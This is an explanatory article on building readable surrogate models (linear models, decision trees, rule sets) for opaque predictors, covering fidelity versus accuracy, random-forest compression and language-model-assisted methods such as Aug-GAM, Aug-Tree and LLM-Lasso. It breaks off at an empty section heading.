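# Using language models to turn opaque models into linear models, decision trees and rules

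## What a surrogate model is and how one is fitted

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can read the simple one in its place. The complicated model may be a neural network, a collection of several hundred decision trees, or a commercial service that returns predictions without showing how it made them. Such models are now used in credit scoring and medical diagnosis, where people usually want to know what a model does before relying on it. Researchers have built surrogates since the mid-1990s. Large language models provide new ways to build them, because they can propose features, answer questions about a case and write rules or code. The older methods don't need a language model, but most of the difficulties that come up later already appear in them.

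The opaque model, f, is the model somebody wants to explain. People cannot read its workings, or can only query it from outside. The surrogate is g. Both models take the same input x, a list of feature values, and return an output. Engineers also call a fast emulator of a slow simulation a "surrogate", and such emulators are often opaque themselves, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. Here the word always means a readable model.

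Suppose f is a bank's model that predicts which loan applicants will default. A surrogate for it could take any of these forms (the numbers are invented):

- A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: risk = 0.05 + 0.08 × missed payments + 0.30 × debt-to-income ratio.
- An additive model also sums one separate contribution per feature, but a contribution can follow a curve: the risk from a new job falls steeply for two years and then stays flat. A linear model is the simplest case.
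- A decision tree runs the input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction: if missed payments exceed two, predict default; otherwise, if debt exceeds 45% of income, predict default; otherwise predict repayment.
- A rule set is a short list of if-then conditions, often weighted, whose combined votes give the prediction: two points for more than two missed payments, one for debt above 45% of income, one for less than a year in the job, and default at two points or more.

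A model in one of these forms is not always readable. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) find no universal consensus on what makes a model interpretable, only general agreement that these forms are comprehensible while they have few parameters. A decision tree with 2,000 leaves, for example, is too large for a person to read. The forms also differ in what they can express. If missed payments matter only for applicants who are deep in debt, a tree can represent that by testing debt first and then missed payments, but an additive model cannot, because it gives missed payments the same contribution whatever the debt is.

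### The standard recipe

Fitting a surrogate takes three steps. Collect a sample of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, perhaps from the data that trained f. Run f on each of them and record its outputs. Then search a readable class of models G for the member that minimises the average disagreement with those outputs plus a penalty for size:

$$\min_{g \in G}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, g(x_i)\big) \;+\; \lambda\, R(g)$$

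Here ℓ is the disagreement on one input. For yes-or-no outputs it is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, and for numerical outputs it is usually the squared difference. R(g) counts leaves, rules or non-zero weights, and λ is the penalty for each one. Vidal and Ferry give the same objective in a more general form. The objective does not include the true outcomes (who defaulted).

The choice of λ determines how much detail the surrogate keeps. Suppose a tree with 4 leaves disagrees with f on 8% of the sample, and a tree with 20 leaves disagrees on 5%. If λ is 0.005 per leaf, the objective is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 for the small tree and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for the large one, so minimizing it selects the small tree. If λ is 0.001 per leaf, the values are 0.084 and 0.070, and minimizing selects the large tree. The right λ depends on how much the reader can take in, which the data can't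 determine.

Searching G exactly is slow. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take exponentially long as problems grow. The usual shortcut for trees is CART, a greedy algorithm that tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that leaves f's outputs most uniform on each side, and repeats the search within each side until a further split would leave too few cases in a leaf. It never revisits an early split. For a linear surrogate, a comparable shortcut starts with a constant and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit, until no addition helps. Exact solvers exist for small trees and rule lists, and Vidal and Ferry note that one could reuse them for surrogates by replacing the true labels with f's outputs.

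The objective sums only over the sampled inputs, so the fit does not directly constrain g anywhere else. The choice of sample is therefore part of the surrogate's definition. A global surrogate uses inputs from the whole range that f handles and has to approximate f for all of them, while a local surrogate covers only inputs close to a single case. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016). *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) describes LIME as generating altered copies of one case and training a small model, typically linear, on f's outputs for them. The model's weights describe how f behaves close to that case and may be quite wrong further away.

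### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is how closely g's outputs match f's, whether or not f's outputs are correct. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the true outcomes. The two are easy to confuse. In an invented example with ten yes-or-no cases, the opaque model f gets cases 1 to 8 right and cases 9 and 10 wrong. Surrogate T gives the same answer as f on every case except case 1. Surrogate S gives the correct answer on every case except case 1.

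| | f | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Cases 2–8 | right | right | right |
| Cases 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Fidelity to f | | 90% | 70% |

Although S is the better predictor, it is the worse explanation of f. S correctly indicates that applicant 9 should have got the loan, but this doesn't help explain why f turned the applicant down. Cases 9 and 10 are also the ones an auditor would most want to see, and S doesn't show what f did in either.

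Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other. With only two possible answers, f and g disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Their rate of disagreement therefore can't be larger than the sum of their error rates or smaller than the difference between them. T disagrees with f as little as possible (30% − 20% = 10%), and S as much as possible (10% + 20% = 30%). If f is wrong on 2% of cases and g on 3%, fidelity is at least 95%, even if g was fitted to the true outcomes without using any of f's outputs. High fidelity to a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has captured anything specific to that model.

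An average can also conceal where the disagreement lies. For surrogate trees, *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a fidelity to each leaf, namely the estimated probability that the opaque model gives the same prediction for inputs that end up there. A tree with 90% fidelity overall might be near-perfect in most leaves and close to a coin toss in one, and a reader whose case falls into that one leaf needs to know. (How to test fidelity properly, on which inputs and against what baseline, is a subject of its own.)

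### How well trees and linear models follow a random forest

Much of the evidence on classical surrogates concerns random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, with each split chosen from a random subset of the features. The forest averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. A person can read a single tree if it is small, but 500 trees together are too much to follow.

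In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of reducing a 500-tree forest to a readable surrogate. They used 67 public data sets, 28 with a number as the output (regression) and 39 with a category (classification). They limited the size of most surrogates, usually by requiring every leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training cases, and measured agreement with the forest on held-out data.

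SLIM, which grows a shallow tree and fits a separate additive model in each leaf, came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 regression sets. The plain linear model ranked among the best three on 14 sets but beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues did not try linear models for classification. In that setting, inTrees, which extracts if-then rules from the forest's own trees and puts them in an ordered list, had the best average rank. Two kinds of single tree fitted to the forest's predictions came next.

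Perhaps more surprisingly, a linear model was among the three best surrogates for the 500-tree forest on 14 of the regression sets, which is half of them. On 12 of those 14, the top three also included GUIDE, another method that can fall back on a single linear model. This suggests that the forest had learned something close to a linear function on those sets. As the study cautions, it does not show that the process that produced the data is linear.

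Because these results are ranks, a method can come first on 23 data sets without closely matching the forest on any of them. Coverage was also uneven because several methods crashed or exceeded a 24-hour limit on some data sets. The comparison used settings that were not tuned to individual data sets.

Surrogate sizes are hard to compare because the counts don't always cover the whole model. In the study's simulations, most of the tree methods and two of the rule methods used fewer than ten splits or conditions, while the linear model needed up to 77 coefficients. But the count for SLIM includes only its splits and omits the weights inside its leaves, of which a tree with five leaves and twenty features can have a hundred. The most compact method, which builds one artificial tree to represent the forest, needed only three or four splits on the regression simulations, and its predictions were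 among the furthest from the forest's.

In the simulations with linear effects, the linear surrogate was one of the two closest to the forest's predictions, but the set of features it used matched the forest's poorly. On the regression benchmarks, the method that picks the single most typical tree from the forest matched the forest's use of features best but its predictions comparatively badly, and in one simulation the tree it picked had 671 splits. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement in predictions does not by itself justify reading the surrogate's decisions as the forest's. This seems right, and it limits the recipe above whatever the value of λ, because the objective compares f and g only by their outputs. When two features rise and fall together, g can use one while f uses the other, and their outputs will hardly differ.

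When a single tree misses too much, a surrogate can use several. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, sorted the trees of a forest into as many as ten clusters of similar trees and took one representative from each. Larger sets of representatives generally approximated the forest better. However, the reader must then follow several trees and average their outputs, which is the same difficulty as reading the original forest, on a smaller scale.

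### Compressing a forest into one tree without loss

Every approximate surrogate leaves some cases on which g and f disagree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected that such surrogates add another layer of opacity and possible error, and Vidal and Ferry present exact surrogates as the response. An exact copy is possible for forests. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a forest on every possible input, including inputs that no data set contains.

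The method rests on the fact that a forest uses only finitely many thresholds. Together they cut the space of inputs into boxes, and inside any one box the forest's vote never changes. The algorithm then works on regions made up of boxes. If every box in a region has the same winning class, the region needs no split at all. Otherwise the depth it needs is one plus the depth of the deeper of its two parts, for whichever cut makes that number smallest. In symbols, with Φ for the minimal depth:

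$$\Phi(\text{region}) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \big\{\, 1 + \max\big(\Phi(\text{left}),\, \Phi(\text{right})\big) \big\}$$

The algorithm stores each answer for reuse and skips cuts that cannot improve on the best found so far. Even so, the problem is NP-hard, as is checking whether a given tree matches a given forest. Running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

Vidal and colleagues tested this on six data sets, using forests of just ten trees of depth three. The forests had 51.2 leaves on average. The exact trees averaged 567.0 leaves when the algorithm minimised depth and 227.1 when it minimised the number of leaves. The leaf-minimising tree was smaller than the forest on three of the six sets (11.9 leaves against 42.6 in the best case). On the other three it was several times larger, with 890.1 leaves against 61.1 for the breast cancer data. That tree is exact but too large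 to read, and forests used in practice have hundreds of trees rather than ten.

Much of the exact tree's size comes from splits for inputs that never occur, such as patients who are both male and pregnant, because the tree has to reproduce the forest's vote on those too. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split with no training case on one of its sides, the average number of leaves fell from 567.0 to 32.8. The pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input. Average accuracy fell only from 0.804 to 0.803, but accuracy does not measure how closely a tree matches the forest, as the ten cases showed. Accuracy fell slightly on the breast cancer data and rose slightly on a diabetes data set, so the pruned trees must have differed from the forest on at least some real cases.

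More recently, *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) compresses a tree ensemble with a narrower guarantee: the compressed model must match the original only on plausible inputs where the original's confidence exceeds a chosen margin. The procedure solves for a small set of trees, searches for an input in that region on which the two models differ, adds it as a constraint and solves again, until it can prove that no such input remains. The result is a smaller ensemble, not a single tree. Ignoring implausible inputs is easy to accept. The argument for ignoring low-confidence inputs is that equally accurate models disagree on them anyway, so an exact copy would only preserve an arbitrary choice. That is a good reason when the aim is a compact predictor, but a poor one when the aim is to explain f to the people affected by its decisions, because an applicant whom f narrowly refused was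 still refused, and the smaller model may not reproduce that decision.

### Two targets, and where language models come in

The same method can explain a dataset instead of a model when we replace f(xᵢ) in the objective with the true outcome yᵢ. g then summarises how features relate to outcomes in the world, and we measure its accuracy on new cases rather than its faithfulness to f. In the ten-case example, we would keep S if the target is the dataset and T if the target is f.

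The difference between the two targets varies in practice. For reference, Mairhöfer and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to the true outcomes. In their regression simulations, its predictions were among the furthest from the forest's of all the methods compared. In their three classification simulations, it matched the forest's predictions about as well as a tree fitted to those predictions.

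*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) organises the field around this distinction. It separates explaining an existing model (in its case a language model) from using a language model to help explain a dataset. Fitting a model to the data and then studying it still counts as explaining the dataset if the researcher wants to understand the patterns in the data. All of the paper's examples of readable models built with a language model's help belong to the dataset category. Applying such a method to an opaque model f takes little more than a change of labels, but the method's published results don't carry over, because g's accuracy doesn't measure its fidelity to f.

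Language models are most useful here when the inputs are text. Linear models and small trees do well on tables, where each column already means something. In text, the raw features are tens of thousands of words, most of which are absent from any given document, and the meaning depends on how the words combine. Singh and colleagues describe two ways a language model can help.

The first approach produces a fully interpretable model. A language model helps build a linear model or a decision tree over words and short phrases. The finished model makes predictions without the language model, so a person can check every calculation by hand. Singh and colleagues report that such models are surprisingly accurate and often outperform much larger language models.

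A partially interpretable model still calls a language model when it makes predictions. It is typically a prompt chain, a sequence or tree of calls in which the answer to one call determines the next call or becomes part of its input. People can read the overall plan and inspect each intermediate answer, but an opaque model produces those answers. A linear model whose feature values are a language model's replies to questions is also partially interpretable if it needs those replies at prediction time, even if its weights are easy to read. Vidal and Ferry instead use "partially interpretable" for a hybrid that sends some inputs to a readable model and the rest to an opaque one.

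Both kinds carry a risk that CART does not. A language model has prior knowledge of loans, diseases and most other subjects, and that knowledge can end up in the surrogate whether or not it matches how f behaves.

A language model can take any of these roles in building a surrogate:

- It supplies features during training, and the finished model runs without it.
- It answers plain-language questions about each input, and the answers serve as features.
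- It carries out the individual steps of a prompt chain whose overall structure people can read.
- It writes the tree, the rules or the program directly.
- It queries the opaque model and writes a surrogate from the answers.
- It revises a program repeatedly until the program's decisions match those of a neural network.

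## Language models that supply features during training and are then removed

Aug-GAM and Aug-Tree, which classify short texts such as film reviews, are the best-known fully interpretable models built with a language model's help. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) introduced both under the name Aug-imodels (augmented interpretable models). The journal version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023), calls Aug-GAM "Aug-Linear" but describes the same method.

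Both methods address a shortage of data. The usual readable model of text is a linear model with one feature per n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. Single words aren't enough, because "not good" means something other than "not" plus "good". But there are many possible longer n-grams, and most are rare. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences. In Financial Phrasebank, a set of news sentences with sentiment labels, 91% of the three-word sequences appear only once. An ordinary linear model learns each weight separately, so it learns most of them from a single example, and it has no weight for a phrase that wasn't in the training data.

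### Aug-GAM: one weight vector for every phrase

Aug-GAM makes phrases with similar meanings share what the model learns:

1. Split the text into n-grams. Cross-validation (fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest) determines how long they should be.
2. Feed each n-gram to a language model on its own and take its embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Singh and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters.
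3. Add up the embeddings of all the n-grams in the text.
4. Fit a single weight vector w, so that its dot product with the sum predicts the label.

With φ(p) for the embedding of phrase p and β for a constant, the score of a text is

$$\text{score} = \beta + w \cdot \sum_i \varphi(p_i) = \beta + \sum_i w \cdot \varphi(p_i)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear model. Each phrase adds its own coefficient, w · φ(p), whatever else is in the text. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, that w = (2, −1) and β = 0.2, and that the text is "not good", which contains three n-grams (all numbers invented):

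| Phrase | Embedding | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| not | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| good | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 |
| not good | (−0.6, 0.9) | −1.2 − 0.9 = −2.1 |
| Sum | (0.3, 1.6) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |

Adding the three coefficients gives −1.0, the same as multiplying w by the summed embedding. Adding the constant gives a score of −0.8, which the logistic function converts to a 31% probability that the text is positive.

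Because a phrase's coefficient never changes, the user can compute it once for every n-gram in the training texts, store the results in a lookup table and discard BERT. Making a prediction then only requires looking up coefficients and adding them, which can be done without a graphics processor. For three-word phrases, the table is roughly a thousand times smaller than BERT.

The table can also cover phrases that were absent from the training data, since BERT can embed any phrase. Singh and colleagues fitted a model only to one- and two-word phrases from SST2, a set of film reviews, and then inferred coefficients for three-word phrases. These had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary linear model trained on three-word phrases. However, the model is only partially interpretable if the user needs BERT for new phrases at prediction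 time.

Once BERT is removed, a reader can check one prediction by hand, but the table of coefficients is too large to take in as a whole. Financial Phrasebank has 39,597 distinct three-word sequences, and Emotion, a set of tweets, has 201,404. Some entries are unnecessary, since removing the smaller half of the coefficients made models that use phrases of up to four words more accurate on both datasets. The table also doesn't show why "not good" gets −2.1, because the reason lies in BERT's embedding, which nobody can read.

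### What separate embeddings give up

BERT normally reads a whole text at once, so the embedding of each word depends on the words around it. Aug-GAM gives this up to make the model additive. The word "sick" has one coefficient, whether it means "ill" or "excellent", and only neighbouring words in the same n-gram can change its effect. BERT still combines the words within an n-gram, so "not bad" can get a positive coefficient even though "not" and "bad" are both negative. But the model can't capture a contrast between the start and end of a long sentence.

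The percentages below give some idea of how much accuracy this approach loses. "Fine-tuned" means that BERT received further training on the labels of the data set in question.

| | Financial Phrasebank (3 classes) | Rotten Tomatoes (2) | SST2 (2) | Emotion (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-GAM, fine-tuned BERT | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Aug-GAM, BERT as released | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 |
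| Ordinary linear model on n-grams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT reading the whole text | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted without examples | 39.6 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-J, prompted without examples | 27.0 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 19.3 |

Aug-GAM beat the ordinary linear model by 4 to 8 points on three datasets and by half a point on the tweets. Fine-tuned BERT beat Aug-GAM by 4 to 6 points on all four.

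The second row matters most for understanding where the gain comes from. With BERT as released, Aug-GAM beat the ordinary linear model only on Rotten Tomatoes, tied on SST2 and did far worse on the tweets. So most of the improvement seems to come from what BERT learned from the labels during fine-tuning, and less from its general knowledge of English. (The pattern isn't uniform. With DistilBERT, a smaller relative, the untuned embeddings did better on three of the four sets.)

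The paper's abstract emphasises that Aug-GAM can outperform GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, but the comparison is weak because GPT-J was not trained on the tasks. GPT-J scored 27.0% on a three-way choice, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

Aug-GAM can also be combined with BERT. Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM's predictions for the half of the texts on which it was most confident, and fine-tuned BERT's for the rest. Average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT on every text. Vidal and Ferry call the share of inputs handled by the readable part a hybrid's transparency, which is 50% here. But the texts that need BERT are the difficult ones, and people probably want explanations for those most.

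### Aug-Tree: splits on groups of phrases

Aug-Tree changes how CART, the greedy tree algorithm, makes each split. CART first picks the single phrase whose presence or absence best separates the labels. Aug-Tree then prompts a language model (GPT-3 in the paper) for 100 similar phrases and tries adding them to the split one at a time, keeping each phrase that does not worsen the separation. The finished split tests whether a text contains the original phrase or any of the added ones.

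Suppose a branch holds ten reviews, five positive and five negative, and CART picks "not good", which occurs in two of the negative ones. GPT-3 suggests "poor" and "awful" as synonyms, and the algorithm tests each against the data. If "poor" occurs in two more negative reviews, adding it lowers the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the two sides of the split are, from 0.375 to 0.167. If "awful" occurs in three positive reviews ("an awful lot of fun"), also adding it would raise the impurity to 0.476, so the algorithm drops it.

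Removing duplicates left an average of 83.3 candidate phrases per split, and checking them against the data eliminated all but an average of 0.8. The remaining phrases seem sensible. Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original one, and the average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings.

Single trees still improved somewhat. Singh and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive text above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the tweets, reduced to sadness against joy, Aug-Tree scored 0.680 and CART 0.574. On Rotten Tomatoes, Aug-Tree scored 0.622 and CART 0.599. But these trees are poor classifiers. On SST2, which has two classes, an Aug-Tree was right 57.1% of the time and Aug-GAM 86.9%, probably because a small tree tests for only a few groups of phrases and most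 reviews contain none of them.

The number of language-model calls needed to fit an Aug-Tree is proportional to the number of splits. Prediction only checks the input text for certain phrases at each split along one path of the tree, so it needs no language-model calls.

### Predicting brain activity

Singh and colleagues also applied both methods to functional MRI scans of one person listening to stories. The scans divide the brain into 95,556 small regions called voxels. A separate model predicted each voxel's response from the preceding 20 words. They trained the models on 9,461 time points and tested them on 291 from a new story.

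Averaged over all voxels, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.062 for the best version of Aug-GAM and 0.053 for the best version that used BERT directly. Both are tiny because language hardly predicts activity in most voxels. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the correlations were 0.586 and 0.524. The readable model therefore predicted better here, unlike in the text classification tasks.

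In the voxel that Aug-GAM predicted best, the phrases with the largest coefficients expressed questioning or disbelief, such as "are you sure" and "wow I never". Two other voxels responded when a text contained both "says" and a pronoun ("me" or "you"), and Aug-Tree predicted them better than Aug-GAM. The two words can be far apart in a sentence, so a short n-gram may not contain both, but a tree can test for one and then the other. These interpretations are hypotheses. The paper proposes testing them with follow-up scans on new texts but doesn't include any such scans.

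### From labels to an opaque model's outputs

All of these models learned from labelled data or measured responses, so they explain a dataset. If an opaque model f supplied the labels instead, Aug-GAM's four steps would stay the same, but several other things would change.

Someone would also have to fine-tune BERT on f's outputs instead of the true labels, because embeddings learned from the true labels encode the correct answers, even for texts that f gets wrong. This would place a second opaque model between f and the table.

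Sharing between phrases may also become a drawback. Suppose that, through a fault in its training data, f treats "not very amusing" as praise. An ordinary linear model gives this phrase its own weight and can capture the error if the phrase occurs often enough. Aug-GAM derives the coefficient from the phrase's embedding, which is probably close to that of "not very funny", so the coefficient will tend to be negative and hide the fault. Agreement with human ratings, cited above in Aug-GAM's favour, is not evidence of fidelity to f. Aug-Tree looks safer here because it keeps a suggested phrase only if the phrase fits f's outputs on the sample.

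However, the opaque model f can label as many texts as the user has the compute to run, and it may return probabilities instead of only classes. This eases the shortage of data that motivated Aug-GAM. With enough queries, an ordinary linear model on n-grams might do as well as Aug-GAM.

Neither version of the Aug-imodels paper runs this experiment, and there seems to be no published test of Aug-GAM or Aug-Tree as a surrogate for another model. The closest work covers parts of the question:

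- Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted additive models to the predictions of neural networks. They found that the resulting curves described the networks' behaviour and gave insight into it, but their method involves no language model.
- Ye, Khabsa and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Distillation*, trained models made up mostly of n-gram embeddings to imitate RoBERTa-Large, a bigger relative of BERT. The imitations kept 97% of its performance on average over six tasks and ran up to 600 times faster. But they have up to billions of parameters, so nobody could read them, and performance retained is not the same as fidelity.
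- *Learning to Explain* (2025) fits a readable surrogate to a language model's own predictions, using typical sentences instead of phrase coefficients. Its training also uses estimates of which words the original model relied on. This goes beyond matching outputs, though the surrogate depends on how good those estimates are.

Aug-GAM's accuracy figures can't replace such a test. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that linear surrogates closely matching a neural network's outputs were in several cases much less accurate than linear models fitted directly to the data.

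### Choosing features for tables

In a table the features already exist, and a language model can help by choosing among them. *LLM-Select* prompts the model to score each feature using only names, without the training data. For example, the model scores how important "blood pressure" is for predicting "heart failure". With GPT-4, these selections performed about as well as the Lasso, a linear model whose penalty on the size of the weights drives many of them to exactly zero.

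Selecting features by name can fail badly when the names are misleading. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) shuffled the column names of a house-price table. They had Qwen2.5-7B select columns using each column's name and summary statistics, but not its relationship to the price. After the shuffle, it chose many of the same names, which now belonged to other columns, and its selections before and after had no actual column in common. A model trained on the selected columns explained 0.886 of the variation in price before the shuffle and 0.542 after.

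Correct names did carry information on a Parkinson's disease data set, where the same measure was 0.712 with the real names and 0.296 with anonymous ones. Across six test sets, however, statistical selectors generally did better than the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, even when restricted to about the same number of features. Qwen2.5-7B is small by current standards, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B came closer to the statistical methods but kept twice as many features.

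LLM-Lasso lets the data decide how far to trust the language model. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, prompt it for a penalty vⱼ between 0.1 and 1 for each feature, low for features it considers important, and then fit the weights βⱼ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(y_i - \beta_0 - x_i \cdot \beta\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j v_j^{\,\eta}\, |\beta_j|$$

Cross-validation picks the exponent η. At η = 0 every feature has the same penalty, which is the plain Lasso. At η = 1, a feature with v = 0.1 has a tenth of the penalty of a feature with v = 1, and at η = 2 it has a hundredth. If the language model's values of v don't help predict the held-out cases, cross-validation should pick an η close to zero.

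In the main tests, which classified cancer types using 1,000 to 1,592 genes as features, LLM-Lasso misclassified fewer samples than the plain Lasso. To test the method without useful knowledge from the language model, Zhang and colleagues replaced the names of the 800 most relevant genes with random strings. GPT-4o made up reasons for its scores, but LLM-Lasso remained about as accurate as the plain Lasso. Selecting features directly by GPT-4o's scores did worse than selecting them at random.

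The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that LLM-Lasso is guaranteed never to perform worse than the Lasso. That guarantee holds only for the error measured in cross-validation, which is a noisy estimate of performance when there are few cases. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, simulated data with 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered, and only 100 or 250 cases. They generated importance scores of varying quality to stand in for a language model's. With mediocre or random scores, LLM-Lasso's error in estimating the weights was up to 1.64 times the plain Lasso's. They propose a Bayesian model that starts with a 50% probability of ignoring the scores. It did about as well as its baseline when the scores were random, and it cut the error to about a quarter of the baseline's when they were good. If the target is f instead of the true outcomes,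 either method would check the language model's scores against f's behaviour, which selecting features by name alone never does.

Repeated feedback is another way to correct the language model. In *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026), one language model proposes features and another reviews the choice, alongside reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). On one medical data set with 19 features, accuracy was 76.7% with both and 71.6% with neither. Removing only the reviewer lowered accuracy to 69.0%, so the unreviewed proposals seem to have been slightly worse than no proposals.

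An additive model may also need interactions, such as a term for missed payments and debt together. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) find these with TabPFN in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. TabPFN is a network trained on many artificial tables. It is not a language model and does not use the meaning of column names. Their method, TabDistill, fits TabPFN to the data and hides different combinations of features to see which ones jointly affect its predictions. The most frequent combinations become terms in an additive model.

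Jia and colleagues compared nine selection methods, seven of them variants of their own, on 79 small data sets. With one interaction allowed, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82 on the regression sets, against 3.56 for FAST, the standard greedy method. With eight interactions, the ranks were closer, at 4.23 and 4.91. In data on used Fiat 500 prices, TabDistill detected a three-way effect in which location affects the price differently for sport and other models. FAST cannot represent this effect because it considers only pairs.

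The final additive model learns from the true prices, so it is not a surrogate for TabPFN. But the search for interactions needs only a model's outputs, so one could run it on f itself. The interaction terms would then reflect which features f combines, without a language model's guess.

More recently, language models have also designed the fitting procedure. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repeatedly rewrite a regression program to make it accurate and easy for a language model to follow. One result, an additive model called HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate as TabPFN across 65 data sets and makes predictions without a language model. These programs, too, were fitted to true outcomes rather than to another model's outputs.

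## Linear models whose features are questions answered by a language model

A question feature is a feature whose value is a language model's answer to a plain-language question about the input, such as "Does the note mention chest pain?". One question can cover many wordings that Aug-GAM would treat as separate phrases. The surrogate adds up the weighted answers:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, a_k(x)$$

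Here aₖ(x) is the answer to question k about input x, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no, and βₖ is its weight. If the output is a probability, the logistic function converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose an opaque model f reads hospital discharge notes and predicts whether each patient will be readmitted within 30 days. A surrogate with four questions might treat one patient like this (all numbers invented):

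| Question | Weight | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the note mention heart failure? | 1.2 | yes | 1.2 |
| Does the note mention chest pain? | 0.1 | no | 0 |
| Does the patient live alone? | 0.8 | yes | 0.8 |
| Has the hospital booked a follow-up appointment? | −1.1 | no | 0 |
| Intercept | | | −2.0 |
| Sum | | | 0.0 |

A sum of 0 means a 50% risk. A booked appointment would lower the sum to −1.1 and the risk to 25%.

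### Finding the questions

Most methods follow some version of this loop:

1. Propose questions. An expert writes them, or a language model does after reading a description of the task or some examples.
2. Have a language model answer every question for every input.
3. Fit a sparse linear model to f's outputs or to the true outcomes.
4. Drop the questions that contribute little. In the example, chest pain would go.
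5. Find inputs that g gets wrong, ask a language model for a new question that would separate them, and return to step 2.

Suppose f gives a second patient a risk of 85%, but the four answers are the same as for the first. No choice of weights can make g give the two patients different risks, because its inputs are identical. A language model that compares the patients' notes might find that the second patient has stopped taking their medicine, and propose a question about that.

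Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, search for features more systematically. Their features are predicates, statements that a language model marks as true or false of a text. Gradient descent can't adjust a sentence, so they temporarily replace the least useful predicate with a direction in embedding space and adjust that direction to fit the data. They then sort texts along it, ask a language model what the texts at one end have in common, and use its answers as candidates for the new predicate. In a clustering test with known topics, the method recovered "athlete" as "sports" with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match), but its closest match for "artist" was "music", at 0.37.

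In a blog post about this work, Zhong suggests applying the same kind of regression to models. The label could be whether a neuron is active, or whether ChatGPT answered correctly.

### Questions from a radiologist and from GPT-4

In *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist wrote 105 questions about chest X-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?". Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that fits on one graphics card, answered them. Each feature was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A logistic regression on these features predicted 12 findings, such as pneumonia. It was less accurate than either a clinical version of BERT or a linear model over 30,000 words, but both are much harder to read.

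The radiologist had also marked which questions should matter for each finding. On average, a relevant question had a higher weight than an irrelevant one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For lung opacity, this happened only 29% of the time.

One unexpected weight made a sign of pneumothorax (air around the lung) count against atelectasis (deflated lung tissue), although pneumothorax causes atelectasis. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find a pneumothorax often don't go on to report the less urgent condition. If so, the weight accurately reflects the labels despite misrepresenting the medical relationship, and a surrogate should preserve it.

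In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 674 questions for predicting the brain scans of three people listening to stories. The average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.116, about 5% higher than with BERT's embeddings and 7% lower than with the best embeddings from the larger LLaMA models. A sparse regression then cut the list to 29 questions. For the one person whose results the paper reports separately, these gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for an older interpretable model with 985 features.

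### Learning new questions from errors

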